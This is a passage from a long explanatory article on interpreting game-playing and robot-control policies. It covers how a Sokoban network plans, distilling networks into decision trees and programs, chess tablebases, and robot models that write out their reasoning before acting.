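new strength = old strength + ½ (previous push + next push) − ½ (rival push on the same square)

Only the box's square has two competing pushes, right and down. The push down from B stays at −1 because it runs into the wall, and the push right from E stays at 1 because it reaches the target. Suppose the push right from the box's square starts with a slightly higher value than the push down.

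| Update | Right from the box | Right from A | Down from the box | Down from C | Right from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.88 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |

At first, the push right suppresses the correct push, down, which has no strength left after two updates. Meanwhile, negative values spread back from the wall through A, and positive values spread back from the target through D and C. After the third update, down is stronger than right. The network does this without listing the two complete routes and comparing them.

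If the push down from B had a strength of 1 instead of −1, right would win after three updates and the plan would run through the wall. Taufeeque and colleagues made the same kind of change in the real network. On a 20 by 20 level, a route growing backwards from the target hit a wall and faded, and another route replaced it. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the first route persisted and the network's plan went through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change kept the neighbouring part of a route from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. The lower figure is to be expected, because competition between directions also produces negative values in the short-term channels.

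The researchers separately tested the competition between routes on a level with two equally good ones. Normally, one route suppressed the other within the first two steps. When they set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

### Whether this counts as search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They could not find a stored value for each plan. The thinking time the network needed for a level was also unrelated to the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

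The later work found rival routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. A route's strength acts as an unusual kind of value, because it isn't always lower for a longer route even though each step loses points in training. Taufeeque and colleagues put two half-built routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and one 7. When both were two squares short of completion, the network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it kept the shorter one. The network usually picks short routes because they usually connect first.

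This experiment used a single level, but it illustrates a prediction that someone watching the agent play would be unlikely to make. The researchers go further and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. That description is fair only if the strength of a route counts as an evaluation. The network builds, rejects and chooses between partial routes, so it does at least a limited form of search that favors whichever route connects first.

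### How well the explanation holds up

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing them should do more damage than erasing others. Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's value from the previous step to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board, so the channel lost only what it had carried over. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent, and doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Part of that difference could come from erasing more channels, so they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. This cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, about four times as much as erasing the 37 other channels.

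They also edited channels according to their labels to change the agent's move. Editing the box and agent channels together worked in 88.1 per cent of cases, the box channels alone in 86.3 per cent and the agent channels alone in 53.2 per cent. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not limit the test to those moments. Editing the next-action channels worked in about 99 per cent of cases, but these channels come just before the output, so this result is weak evidence about planning.

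Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the older probes had picked up channels that merely accompany the plan. The results support this for the agent's path, where the channels scored 53.2 per cent and the probe 20.7 per cent. For boxes, the figures are 86.3 and 82.5 per cent, each with an uncertainty of more than two points. Reading single channels therefore makes the plan simpler to follow, but it hardly improves control over the plan for boxes.

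The same structure appeared in four more networks that the group trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method, which labelled channels by how well they predicted future moves, found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each network. On the original network, this method agreed only moderately with the hand labels for box and agent channels (F1 score of 73.7 per cent). All four new networks had extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. The replication shows that this design reliably learns this kind of solution, but it doesn't show whether other designs do.

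### From 10 by 10 to 40 by 40

The network was trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and its final layers can't accept any other size. In 2024, the group replaced those layers with a small formula that computes the next move from the hidden state. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions. It also solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on every larger one, however many thinking steps it had.

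The reason was visible in the path channels, where activation weakened as a route grew. After 10 to 15 squares, too little remained to extend the route. If each square passed on 90 per cent of the signal, for example, 21 per cent would be left after 15 squares and 1.5 per cent after 40. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise the 90 per cent to 108 per cent, so the signal would no longer fade.

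Taufeeque and colleagues scaled up the kernels that maintain the hidden state, without retraining the network. It then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40 by 40 version of the level with the dead end. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports that the network solved the level with a factor of 1.2, while a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop and made other activations change chaotically. The appendix's account is plausible because stronger kernels also strengthen wrong routes and make them harder to erase.

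This passes a strong form of the control test, because the researchers changed the weights for a reason and got the improvement they expected. It only partly passes the test of revealing failures in advance, because they already knew that large levels caused trouble. They also used some trial and error. They tried scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, and neither worked as well.

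### What remains unexplained

The explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues left 21 channels unlabelled and can't say how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The labels are also approximate. A formula based on the visible objects and the agent's later moves correlates at only 66 per cent with the box channels and 48 per cent with the combined ones. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds because the formula leaves out rejected routes and gradual changes in strength.

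The clear pattern in the extension kernels comes from averaging many kernels. Many individual kernels show the expected pattern, but most are shifted by a square or have extra weights. The researchers do not report a separate program that carries out the algorithm, so it is unknown how closely the explanation matches what the network does.

These studies also give no results for people, so they don't show whether the network is superhuman. On the hardest levels, Guez and colleagues' larger version solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes of computing, while a search program guided by a smaller network solved 94 per cent in ten hours.

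### What could carry over to stronger systems

Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because a push and a kernel both affect only neighbouring squares. Bush's summary cites this match as a reason for caution. The match is weaker in chess, where a bishop can cross the whole board in one move, and drone racing has no squares. MonoRace's policy also carries no hidden state from one command to the next, so it can't build up a plan over time.

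Other networks may also store routes, even if they build them differently. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to read future box movements from a network without memory, and the probe achieved an F1 score of 84.5 per cent. However, that network computed its plan in one pass and did not improve it over later steps. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without memory, and preliminary probe results for a simplified Pac-Man game.

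Researchers could study other systems in the same order. They would find where the network stores future moves, watch those moves change with extra computing time, edit them, and only then look for the weights that produce them. Researchers have done parts of this in Leela for single future moves. But Leela's individual neurons rarely have clear meanings, so learned features would have to replace channels. A chess plan must also include an opponent's replies, which Sokoban never requires.

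The labour would also grow. People could inspect the Sokoban network's 96 channels one at a time, but the stand-ins for the newer Leela network have nearly half a million features. Automatic labelling helps only when researchers already know which meanings to look for. In Sokoban, those are mostly the four directions a box or the agent can move, but nobody has a comparable list for chess strategy.

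## Readable policies and what readability costs

Reading a trained network is slow even when it succeeds, as it did with the 96 Sokoban channels. Engineers could avoid that work by using a policy that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree, a short program or a formula. For moving a sliding mass in minimum time, this sacrifices no performance, because the optimal law fits on one line. Researchers disagree about which other tasks have readable policies that perform as well, and about how much performance would be lost on the rest.

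### Why strong strategy might resist explanation

In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) call complex superhuman strategies "non-intuitive and difficult to explain". In a strategy game, the value of an action depends on earlier and later states and on what teammates and opponents do. Its benefit may come much later, and the action may look like a mistake until then. They therefore think a simplified model is unlikely to preserve what made the strategy superhuman. They add that existing explanation methods tend to assume a reader who can already judge which action is right, but no such reader exists for a choice like AlphaGo's move 37.

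This is a position paper without experiments, and it calls for better methods instead of claiming that none can work. It also includes some evidence against its own position. After losing to OpenAI Five, a leading Dota 2 player said that people now "pretty much just copy" its style, and that he had wondered why his own side wasn't making the same moves. People evidently find some superhuman play hard to invent but easy to follow once they have seen it.

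Chess endings support the claim much better. An *endgame tablebase* is a computed table that covers every position with a small number of pieces, currently up to seven. A program starts from all the checkmates and works backwards, giving each won or lost position s a distance D to the end, counted in single turns:

D(s) = 0 if s is checkmate

D(s) = 1 + the smallest D among the next positions, if the winning side is to move

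D(s) = 1 + the largest D among the next positions, if the losing side is to move

The winner then always plays the move that leads to the smallest D, which is perfect play. In one ending with seven pieces, the forced win takes more than 500 moves, and nobody has found a set of rules that summarizes them.

In one sense the table does have a short summary, because the rules of chess and the three lines above determine every entry. A few pages of code can express them, so the policy is readable by program size. But a person using the code by hand would have to work through more than 400 trillion positions, which would take over twelve million years at one per second. Chess players lack a description that is both short and quick to apply.

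People have readable methods for winning some chess endings. Any beginner's book explains how a king and rook force checkmate against a lone king. The book's method often takes a few moves longer than the tablebase, which needs at most 16, but it wins every time. The 500-move endings may have a similar method that nobody has discovered, so tablebases don't prove that some strategies are unexplainable. Tablebases' perfect play is also a higher standard than beating people, who play these endings far from perfectly.

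### Rudin's argument and a theorem about mazes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. An explanation that always matched the opaque model could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases that the user can't identify. She also argued that when many different models predict about equally well, as they often do, one of them is likely to be simple. Her main examples came from fields such as criminal justice and medicine, where a few meaningful inputs predict a single outcome. A policy makes a long series of choices that affect one another, so her argument doesn't necessarily apply to it.

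Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that it does carry over to one kind of task. In their maze, the agent moves one step at a time on a grid of whole-number positions in d dimensions. There are k obstacles, each a box whose sides run along the axes. The obstacles and the goal are known in advance, every move costs 1, and moves do what they should. (The result still holds if moves fail at random, provided that the chance of failure is the same everywhere and a failed move leaves the agent in place.) The policy is a decision tree in which each branching point asks whether a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds some number. The theorem states that a tree with a depth of order

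log k + 2ᵈ

always reaches the goal in the fewest possible steps.

The proof shows how to build the tree. For example, a flat maze might have its goal at (0, 0), one obstacle covering x from 3 to 6 and y from −1 to 1, and another covering x from 1 to 3 and y from −6 to −3. Mansour and colleagues extend every side of the obstacles into a line across the whole maze and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines cross at 20 points, which they call corners, and divide the maze into rectangles, each entirely free or entirely blocked. They prove that some shortest route always leaves a free rectangle through one of its corners. An ordinary route-finding program can therefore calculate the distance from each corner to the goal beforehand, and the tree only has to choose a corner.

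An agent at (2, −2) is in the rectangle with x from 1 to 3 and y from −3 to −1. The tree finds this out by repeatedly halving the list of lines, which is where log k comes from. Then it compares the rectangle's four corners:

| Corner | Steps to the corner | Steps from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, −3) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (3, −3) | 2 | 6 | 8 |

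The agent goes to (1, −1) and then to the goal. The 2ᵈ in the theorem comes from this comparison, since a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. That is 4 corners in two dimensions, 8 in three and more than a million in 20, so the result is only useful in low dimensions.

The tree's depth measures only how much work it takes to find one action. With 100 obstacles, reaching a decision takes about 20 questions, but the lines can divide the maze into some 40,000 rectangles, each with its own part of the tree. The tree also stores the corners' distances to the goal only as numbers, so a reader can see that (1, −1) has the smallest total but not which route produces it. In effect, the tree is a compressed tablebase for the maze. It can be compressed because every position in a free rectangle can share the same few stored distances. Chess positions can't be grouped this way, because moving one pawn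 by one square can turn a win into a draw.

So the theorem refutes the general claim that an optimal policy must be unreadable, but it does not cover chess or drone racing. Mansour and colleagues noted in 2022 that no readable policy was known for Go, chess or Atari games, though one might exist that nobody had found.

### Copying a network into a tree

The usual way to get a readable policy for a harder task is to distil a decision tree from a network that already performs well. The simplest method records the situations the network encounters and the actions it takes, then fits a tree to those recordings. This works badly because the recordings contain only situations that a good policy gets into. For example, an expert cart policy always brakes in time, so its recordings don't include a cart rolling fast past the mark. A tree that brakes slightly late will end up in that situation, with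 no example of the right response in its training data.

VIPER, a widely used algorithm from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, gets round this by letting the student make its own mistakes:

1. Run the expert network and record the states it visits, with its action in each.
2. Fit a decision tree to these examples. The fitting program tries many yes-or-no questions about the inputs, keeps the one that best separates the actions, and repeats this within each branch.
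3. Let the tree control the agent, and record the states it reaches.
4. Run the expert on each of those states to find what it would have done there, and add the answers to the pool of examples.
5. Fit a new tree to the whole pool and go back to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

A small tree can't copy every action, so it has to be right where it matters. VIPER uses the expert's own value estimates to decide where that is. Q(s,a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on, and V(s) is the expert's value function. As *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension to several agents, sets it out, VIPER picks training examples with a probability proportional to

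V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where the minimum runs over all actions. The weight is the most that a single wrong action could cost.

Suppose a Sokoban agent stands in an open room. The best move leads to a return of 9.5 and the worst, a step in the wrong direction, leads to 9.3, so the state's weight is 0.2. Now suppose the agent stands next to a box beside a corner. The best move still leads to 9.5, but the worst pushes the box into the corner and leads to −1, so the weight is 10.5. The second state has more than 50 times the weight of the first, so the tree's branches will go toward separating dangerous pushes from safe ones.

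The weight depends only on the worst action in a state, even when a likely error would do less harm. If a third move beside the corner leads to 9.4, confusing it with the best one loses only 0.1, but VIPER still treats the state as critical and may waste branches there. Some networks learn only action probabilities and have no Q. For those, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its value, so a state gets a large weight if the network gives some action a probability near zero.

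The resulting trees can be large. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes VIPER's deep trees as explainable but not simulatable, and distils networks into more compact trees written as programs. It reports that these trees matched the original networks on a varied set of tasks, and that people could edit them to correct unwanted behaviour in Atari games. Editing is a form of the control test, because someone who changes one branch and gets the intended behaviour has understood at least that branch.

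### Formulas and programs

A decision tree that tests one input at a time needs many leaves to represent some very simple policies. The cart formula u = −2x − 3v needs only two multiplications. A tree that reproduces it to within 0.5 m/s², for positions and speeds between −2 and 2, needs at least 384 leaves. Each leaf covers a rectangle of positions and speeds and gives one fixed acceleration. Within a rectangle a metres long and b m/s high, the formula's output varies by 2a + 3b, which can be at most 1 if the leaf's error is to stay within 0.5. The largest such rectangle has an area of 1/24, and the whole region has an area of 16. A tree is better suited to a rule like "if the battery is low, go home", which takes a single branch but can't be combined with normal driving in a plain weighted sum.

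*Symbolic* methods search for formulas directly. A program builds candidate formulas from inputs, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication. It scores each one by the reward it earns or by how well it imitates a network, minus a penalty for length. Then it changes the best candidates slightly and repeats. The resulting formula is readable only if it is short and people can understand what its inputs represent.

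*Programmatic* policies add if-then branches. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, used them to decide the order in which the machines in a factory should process jobs. Their programs don't pick jobs directly. They choose between rules of thumb that factories already use, such as starting with the job that has the most work remaining. One program that their method found reads, in words:

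- Compute 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST. If it is above zero, take the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise compute −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST. If it is above zero, take the job with the fewest operations remaining.
- Otherwise take the shortest operation first.

AM and AO are the shares of available machines and operations. The other three measure how evenly the load is spread over the machines (LD), how evenly the remaining time is spread over the jobs (JD), and the same for the shortest remaining operations (ST). If all five equal 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program chooses the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.8, the first sum falls to −0.32 and the second is 0.45, so the program switches to the fewest operations remaining. A decision takes at most ten multiplications, about three minutes' work by hand.

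To find such a program, the method repeatedly replaces a random part of the current best one and then tunes the numbers in each new version by trial. Hu and colleagues compared the results with a neural network that chose between the same rules of thumb. They measured how much longer each schedule was than the best one known:

| Problem set | Best single rule | Network choosing rules | Readable program | Best neural scheduler listed |
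|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 jobs, 15 machines | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 50 jobs, 20 machines | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| 100 jobs, 20 machines | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The program beat the rule-choosing network on all 16 problem sets in the study. A network can closely approximate any of these programs, so the network lost because its training found a worse solution. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is complete. Neural schedulers that build or improve whole schedules did better than the programs on most sets. The researchers trained a separate program for each problem, so a factory manager who reads one learns little about the program for next week's orders.

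The program is easy to follow, but it contains no explanation of why the weight on ST should be −1.84 or why uneven short operations call for a different rule. The weights are simply the ones that worked, unlike the cart's two gains, which have a physical meaning that an engineer can derive.

Hand-written policies like these already run real machinery. Hu and colleagues note that manufacturers widely use the rules of thumb because they are simple and fast, and the drone Swift relied on a conventional controller to turn its network's commands into motor speeds. Hu and colleagues' own programs have so far scheduled only benchmark problems.

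### Why agreement is a poor measure of a copy

Researchers often judge a distilled policy by its fidelity to the network. Suppose a tree agrees with its network 99 per cent of the time and a game lasts 300 steps. If disagreements occur independently, the chance of getting through the game without one is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. Even with 99.9 per cent agreement, a quarter of all games contain a deviation.

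How much this matters depends on the task. If each deviation wasted one step, the tree would lose three steps in 300. If the first deviation ended the game, as a wrong push can in Sokoban, the tree would last 94 steps on average. Long-horizon planning is closer to the second case, so a tree with high fidelity can still fail nearly every time.

In fast control, low fidelity can be harmless. The formula u = −2.1x − 2.9v gives the same acceleration as the cart formula only when x and v are equal, so its fidelity, measured by exact matches, is practically zero. Yet it also stops the cart on the mark, and it reduces the slower part of a disturbance to a tenth of its size in 1.6 seconds instead of 2.3. For continuous actions, the size of the differences and their effect on the motion are more informative than a count of exact matches.

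Atari results show both kinds of failure. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, trained networks on two games with standard reinforcement learning algorithms and fitted simpler models to them. In MsPacman, a maze game, one simple model chose the same action as its network in 82.9 per cent of states but played badly. In the racing game RoadRunner, a decision tree matched its network in only 54.7 per cent of states but scored slightly higher than the network. The tree probably differed mostly in states where several actions were about equally good, while the MsPacman model must have made some of its rarer mistakes in states where the choice of action mattered a lot. VIPER's weighting of states is meant to prevent such mistakes.

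The RoadRunner tree could replace its network without loss of performance. But it fails as an explanation of the network, because someone who studied the tree would predict the network's action wrongly almost half the time.

Another weakness of the trees as explanations is that they work from 16 numbers into which a neural network has condensed the screen. One branch tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Nobody knows what feature 12 stands for, and Qian and Zhao list this as a limitation. The tree describes only what the policy does after an opaque network has recognised the ghosts and walls.

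### What the comparisons found

In 2025, Kohler and colleagues distilled expert networks into several kinds of small program, including weighted sums, trees and compact networks. More readable policies did not consistently earn less reward, and some earned more. No kind of policy offered the best compromise between readability and reward on every task, as the cart formula and the battery rule would suggest. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a narrower study that presented an improved kind of tree, stated the older view that readable methods could not match deep reinforcement learning.

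Simulated running robots are the clearest case where readable policies perform much worse than less readable ones. For *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, Polenciuc (2025) trained decision trees on recorded movements of three such robots. The scores below are averages over nine tasks, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores.

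| Size of tree | Average score |
|---|---|
| At most 3 questions deep, or at most 8 leaves | 8.0 |
| At most 5 deep, or at most 32 leaves | 10.7 |
| At most 20 deep and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 |
| Up to 30 deep, any number of leaves | 63.6 |
| 1,000 trees working together | 76.8 |

Only trees too large for a person to check performed nearly as well as the opaque model, which was a collection of trees rather than a neural network. Giving each joint its own tree helped somewhat, raising the score from 29.3 to 38.1 at the third size. Polenciuc fitted the trees once to fixed recordings, without VIPER's later rounds of corrections, so the small trees may have performed worse than they could have.

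The thesis also shows that a visible structure doesn't make behaviour predictable. Each tree takes the total reward it should aim for as an extra input. On one task, one tree scored 113.5 when the target was 0.90 and 58.6 when it was 0.85. Another scored 13.6 at 0.85 and 110.3 at 1.00. A reader could simulate either tree one step at a time and still not predict these differences, because the effect builds up over hundreds of steps. Such a tree can therefore fail the test of revealing failures in advance.

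In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned the trees. Their best method counts how often the agent passes through each part of the tree, removes the least-used parts, and runs the policy again. If the reward has dropped too far, the method restores those parts and tries a smaller cut. This check is necessary because a branch that the agent rarely uses may be the one that prevents a crash.

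On simple tasks, the trees performed almost as well as the network. A tree for balancing a pole on a cart kept its performance with six leaves. For two of the running robots, even the unpruned trees earned only 56 and 46 per cent of the network's reward. Polenciuc's trees, trained by a different method, also did poorly there at similar sizes, so trees of this kind probably do perform worse on these tasks. Running requires several joints to respond smoothly to many inputs at once, and a tree has to approximate each smooth response in steps.

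The results for landing a simulated spacecraft are more erratic:

| Leaves | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 63.9% |

The rewards vary too much to conclude that 32 leaves is a natural size for this task. The 32-leaf tree averaged 206 with a spread of 91, and the 31-leaf tree averaged 168 with a spread of 157. The best of many pruned trees will owe part of its score to luck, so whoever picks it should test it again on new runs.

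These studies can't settle the price of readability between them, because they measured it in different ways:

| Study | Measure of readability | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kohler and colleagues | Program size and computing time | Whether the inputs have a meaning |
| Polenciuc | Depth and number of leaves | How the choices add up over many steps |
| Ringer and Tokic | Number of leaves | Whether the questions in the tree make sense to a reader |
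| Hu and colleagues | A limit of four on the program's depth | Whether people can use the program |
| Qian and Zhao | People work out the tree's action by hand | Whether they understand the action |

Only Qian and Zhao ran a study with people. They gave 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning the decision tree and states from MsPacman, asked them to work out which action the tree would choose, and recorded accuracy, response time and trust. This measures simulatability in the strict sense, but a careful participant could answer every question correctly without knowing what any of the 16 features means. A better test would ask participants to predict, with and without the tree, how the agent would behave in situations described in ordinary terms, such as a ghost approaching from the left.

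### Readable policies at champion level

None of the networks that these studies copied had beaten a champion. The studies found that a policy can be readable without performing worse, but their tasks were mostly standard exercises and simulated robots, for which the best policy may well be simple.

MonoRace's policy, which has ten thousand weights, would be a natural next network to distill into a tree. A tree with fixed motor commands at its leaves is unpromising, since a problem with only two inputs and one output already required 384 leaves. A tree that chooses between a few dozen linear formulas would suit the task better, because the network is linear within each region. The Delft team's simulator predicted real lap times well, so researchers could use it to test how many formulas the tree needs to fly laps as fast as the network does.

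Partly readable chess programs have been superhuman for decades. By the usual Elo formula, the result of their 2017 match puts Stockfish, which used a hand-designed evaluation, about 100 points behind AlphaZero. That gap is small compared with Stockfish's lead over the best human players. The two programs also searched differently and ran on different hardware, so the readable evaluation doesn't account for the whole gap. Stockfish was still only partly readable, because a person could follow how it scored a single position, but each move depended on the scores of millions of positions.

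## Policies that state their reasoning in words

A decision tree is readable only if it is small. Some newer policies are far too large to read, but they write a few sentences describing what they will do before they act. Most of them control general-purpose robots that tidy tables or load dishwashers, and none has outperformed the best people at any task. They are relevant to superhuman policies because they seem to offer a plain-language account of a network of any size. That account is useful only if it arrives in time and the action depends on it.

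### A slow planner and a fast controller

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes two models that work together. If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the first model looks up the weather forecast, chooses the clothes and sends the second an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The second, a vision-language-action model that produces the movements, splits the instruction into steps that take a few seconds each. It can also write even smaller steps ("move the gripper to the left") before the robot moves.

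Because the two models communicate in ordinary text, engineers can tell whether a task failed because of a bad plan or a clumsy grasp. When Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash did the planning on a set of long tasks, 44.5 per cent of the sub-tasks failed, including 25.5 per cent that failed because of wrong plans or instructions. With a planner trained for robots, the total fell to 22 per cent and the planning failures to 9 per cent.

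Google released successors to both models in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that thinks about the next step while the robot carries out the current one. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

The robotics company Figure also separates slow planning from fast control. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot with three networks. The slowest interprets the scene and the user's request, then sends the next network the goal as a list of activations instead of words. A person can read the request "walk to the dishwasher and open it", but not the activations. A design that separates planning from control is therefore readable only if its parts communicate in text.

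The table combines rates from *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on Google's first version, with Figure's own rates. It also includes rates for the original Helix from a secondary source, VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*.

| System | Large, slow network | Fast control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | Under 160 ms per answer | 50 commands a second |
| Helix (2025) | 7 to 9 updates a second | 200 commands a second |
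| Helix 02 (2026) | No rate given | 200 joint targets a second, which a third network turns into 1,000 motor commands |

The first Gemini Robotics took about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a movement, yet it sent a command every 20 milliseconds because each output contained a batch of commands, called an *action chunk*. A chunk needs at least 13 commands to last 250 milliseconds. The disadvantage is that the robot carries out most of each chunk without using new images. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) reports that one widely used model executes eight 50-millisecond actions at a time, so it observes the scene only every 400 milliseconds.

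Giving the fast network direct access to new images reduces this problem. In *Leap-VLA* (2026), the fast network processes a new image at every control step, while the large language model runs less often. An action then takes 26.7 milliseconds, compared with 73.9 when the robot has to wait for both.

### Sentences are too slow for motor commands

MonoRace's policy has two milliseconds for each set of motor commands. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists OpenVLA, a common robot model, at about 160 milliseconds per action. OpenVLA writes each action as seven *tokens*, the word fragments that language models produce one at a time, so a token takes at most

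160 / 7 ≈ 23 ms

A ten-token sentence would take 230 milliseconds at that speed. In that time, MonoRace sends 115 sets of commands and, at 100 km/h, flies more than six metres. One robot described below writes 350 tokens before each action, which would take about eight seconds. These times are rough upper estimates, because OpenVLA spends part of the 160 milliseconds processing the image, and faster chips would shorten them. But the model would have to write more than a hundred times faster to fit a ten-token sentence into the two milliseconds between MonoRace's commands.

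Even a model fast enough to describe every motor command in words could explain little at that level. "Set motor three to 71 per cent" only restates the command, without explaining why 71 is better than 68. Words are more useful for choices that last longer, such as which gate comes next or whether to overtake. Similarly, the label for one of Ace's nine skills applies to a whole shot. Helix 02's dishwasher demonstration had 61 actions in four minutes, or about one every four seconds. A planner could easily write a sentence for each action, in which time the fastest network issued about 4,000 commands.

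### Robots that write before they move

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA to do this when controlling a robot arm. Before each action, the model writes out, in order, the task, a plan, the current sub-task, a direction such as "move left", and the positions of the gripper and the objects in the camera image. The researchers call this *embodied* reasoning because it refers to the robot's body and surroundings.

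Each policy was tested in 314 trials on a real robot, with tasks such as putting a mushroom in a pot or finding the edible object on a table. The results table shows success rates, each with a standard error of about four percentage points.

| Policy | Familiar camera position | New camera position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA without written reasoning | 44% | 30% |
| Written reasoning about sub-tasks only | 48% | 48% |
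| Full embodied reasoning | 66% | 64% |
| RT-2-X, a model seven times larger, without written reasoning | 47% | 48% |

Full reasoning clearly helped overall, but it did worse on some tasks. With the familiar camera, success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80 to 30 per cent. Reasoning about sub-tasks, which is closest to what people would call a plan, made little difference with that camera, and most of the gain came from adding the positions of objects. Some of that gain may not come from reasoning, because a network that has to learn where every object is will probably see better even when it writes nothing. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) similarly argues that, in this research, the form of reasoning is so tied to each model's architecture and training that it's hard to identify what improves control.

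The written steps also helped people find mistakes. In one failed trial, the robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, and in its text it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues then tested whether correcting the text would correct the action, using their hardest tasks, on which the robot had succeeded 32 per cent of the time. A person could interrupt once per trial with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to match, and the robot kept the new text for five steps. With these corrections, the robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

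Part of that improvement comes from the person pointing out the robot's mistake. But OpenVLA and RT-2-X gained less from the same kind of help, which was added to their instructions. This kind of correction is a practical success on the control test, and it is easier for users than feature steering, which requires access to the network's activations. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) extends the idea by letting people steer the robot's reasoning with spatial guidance, which can be more precise than a sentence.

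Writing text before every action is slow. Zawalski and colleagues found that the robot ran 24 per cent faster when it kept its high-level text for five steps. It succeeded in 72 per cent of trials instead of 63, but with only 25 trials, that is a difference of about two successes.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* also reports better progress on multi-step tasks when the action model writes its thoughts before acting. In one example, a water bottle slips from the robot's right hand and lands near its left, and the next thought is to pick it up with the left hand. The report claims that people can use these thoughts to predict what the robot will do next. It gives examples but no count of how often people predict correctly.

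*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that written reasoning can make stronger robot models perform worse. The text adds a step between the image and the action, so an error in the text can lead to a wrong action when the model would have chosen correctly from the image alone.

### Chess in words

A language model can also write out a chess calculation, with candidate moves, replies and a verdict on each line. This would give readers a reason for rejecting a move, which a search tree's visit counts do not provide. Anyone could replay the lines on a board and check them with a chess engine.

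Calculating in text is slow, however. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and needs 20 for each position, it covers five positions a second, while AlphaZero searched about 80,000. To compete, it would have to choose extremely well which few lines to examine, and most of its strength would then come from the judgement it uses to choose them, which the text doesn't explain.

General-purpose language models have been much weaker at chess than specialized networks. In the final of a public tournament between such models in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil, but the play was at an amateur level. Leela's network, by contrast, approaches grandmaster level without generating any text. Language models have improved greatly since the tournament, so the result is weak evidence of their strength today.

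### Testing whether the words are the reasons

Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises that the robot can explain its approach while it acts and that users can redirect it in everyday language. Users can see whether the robot follows their instructions, but its explanations are harder to check because the reasons it states can be wrong.

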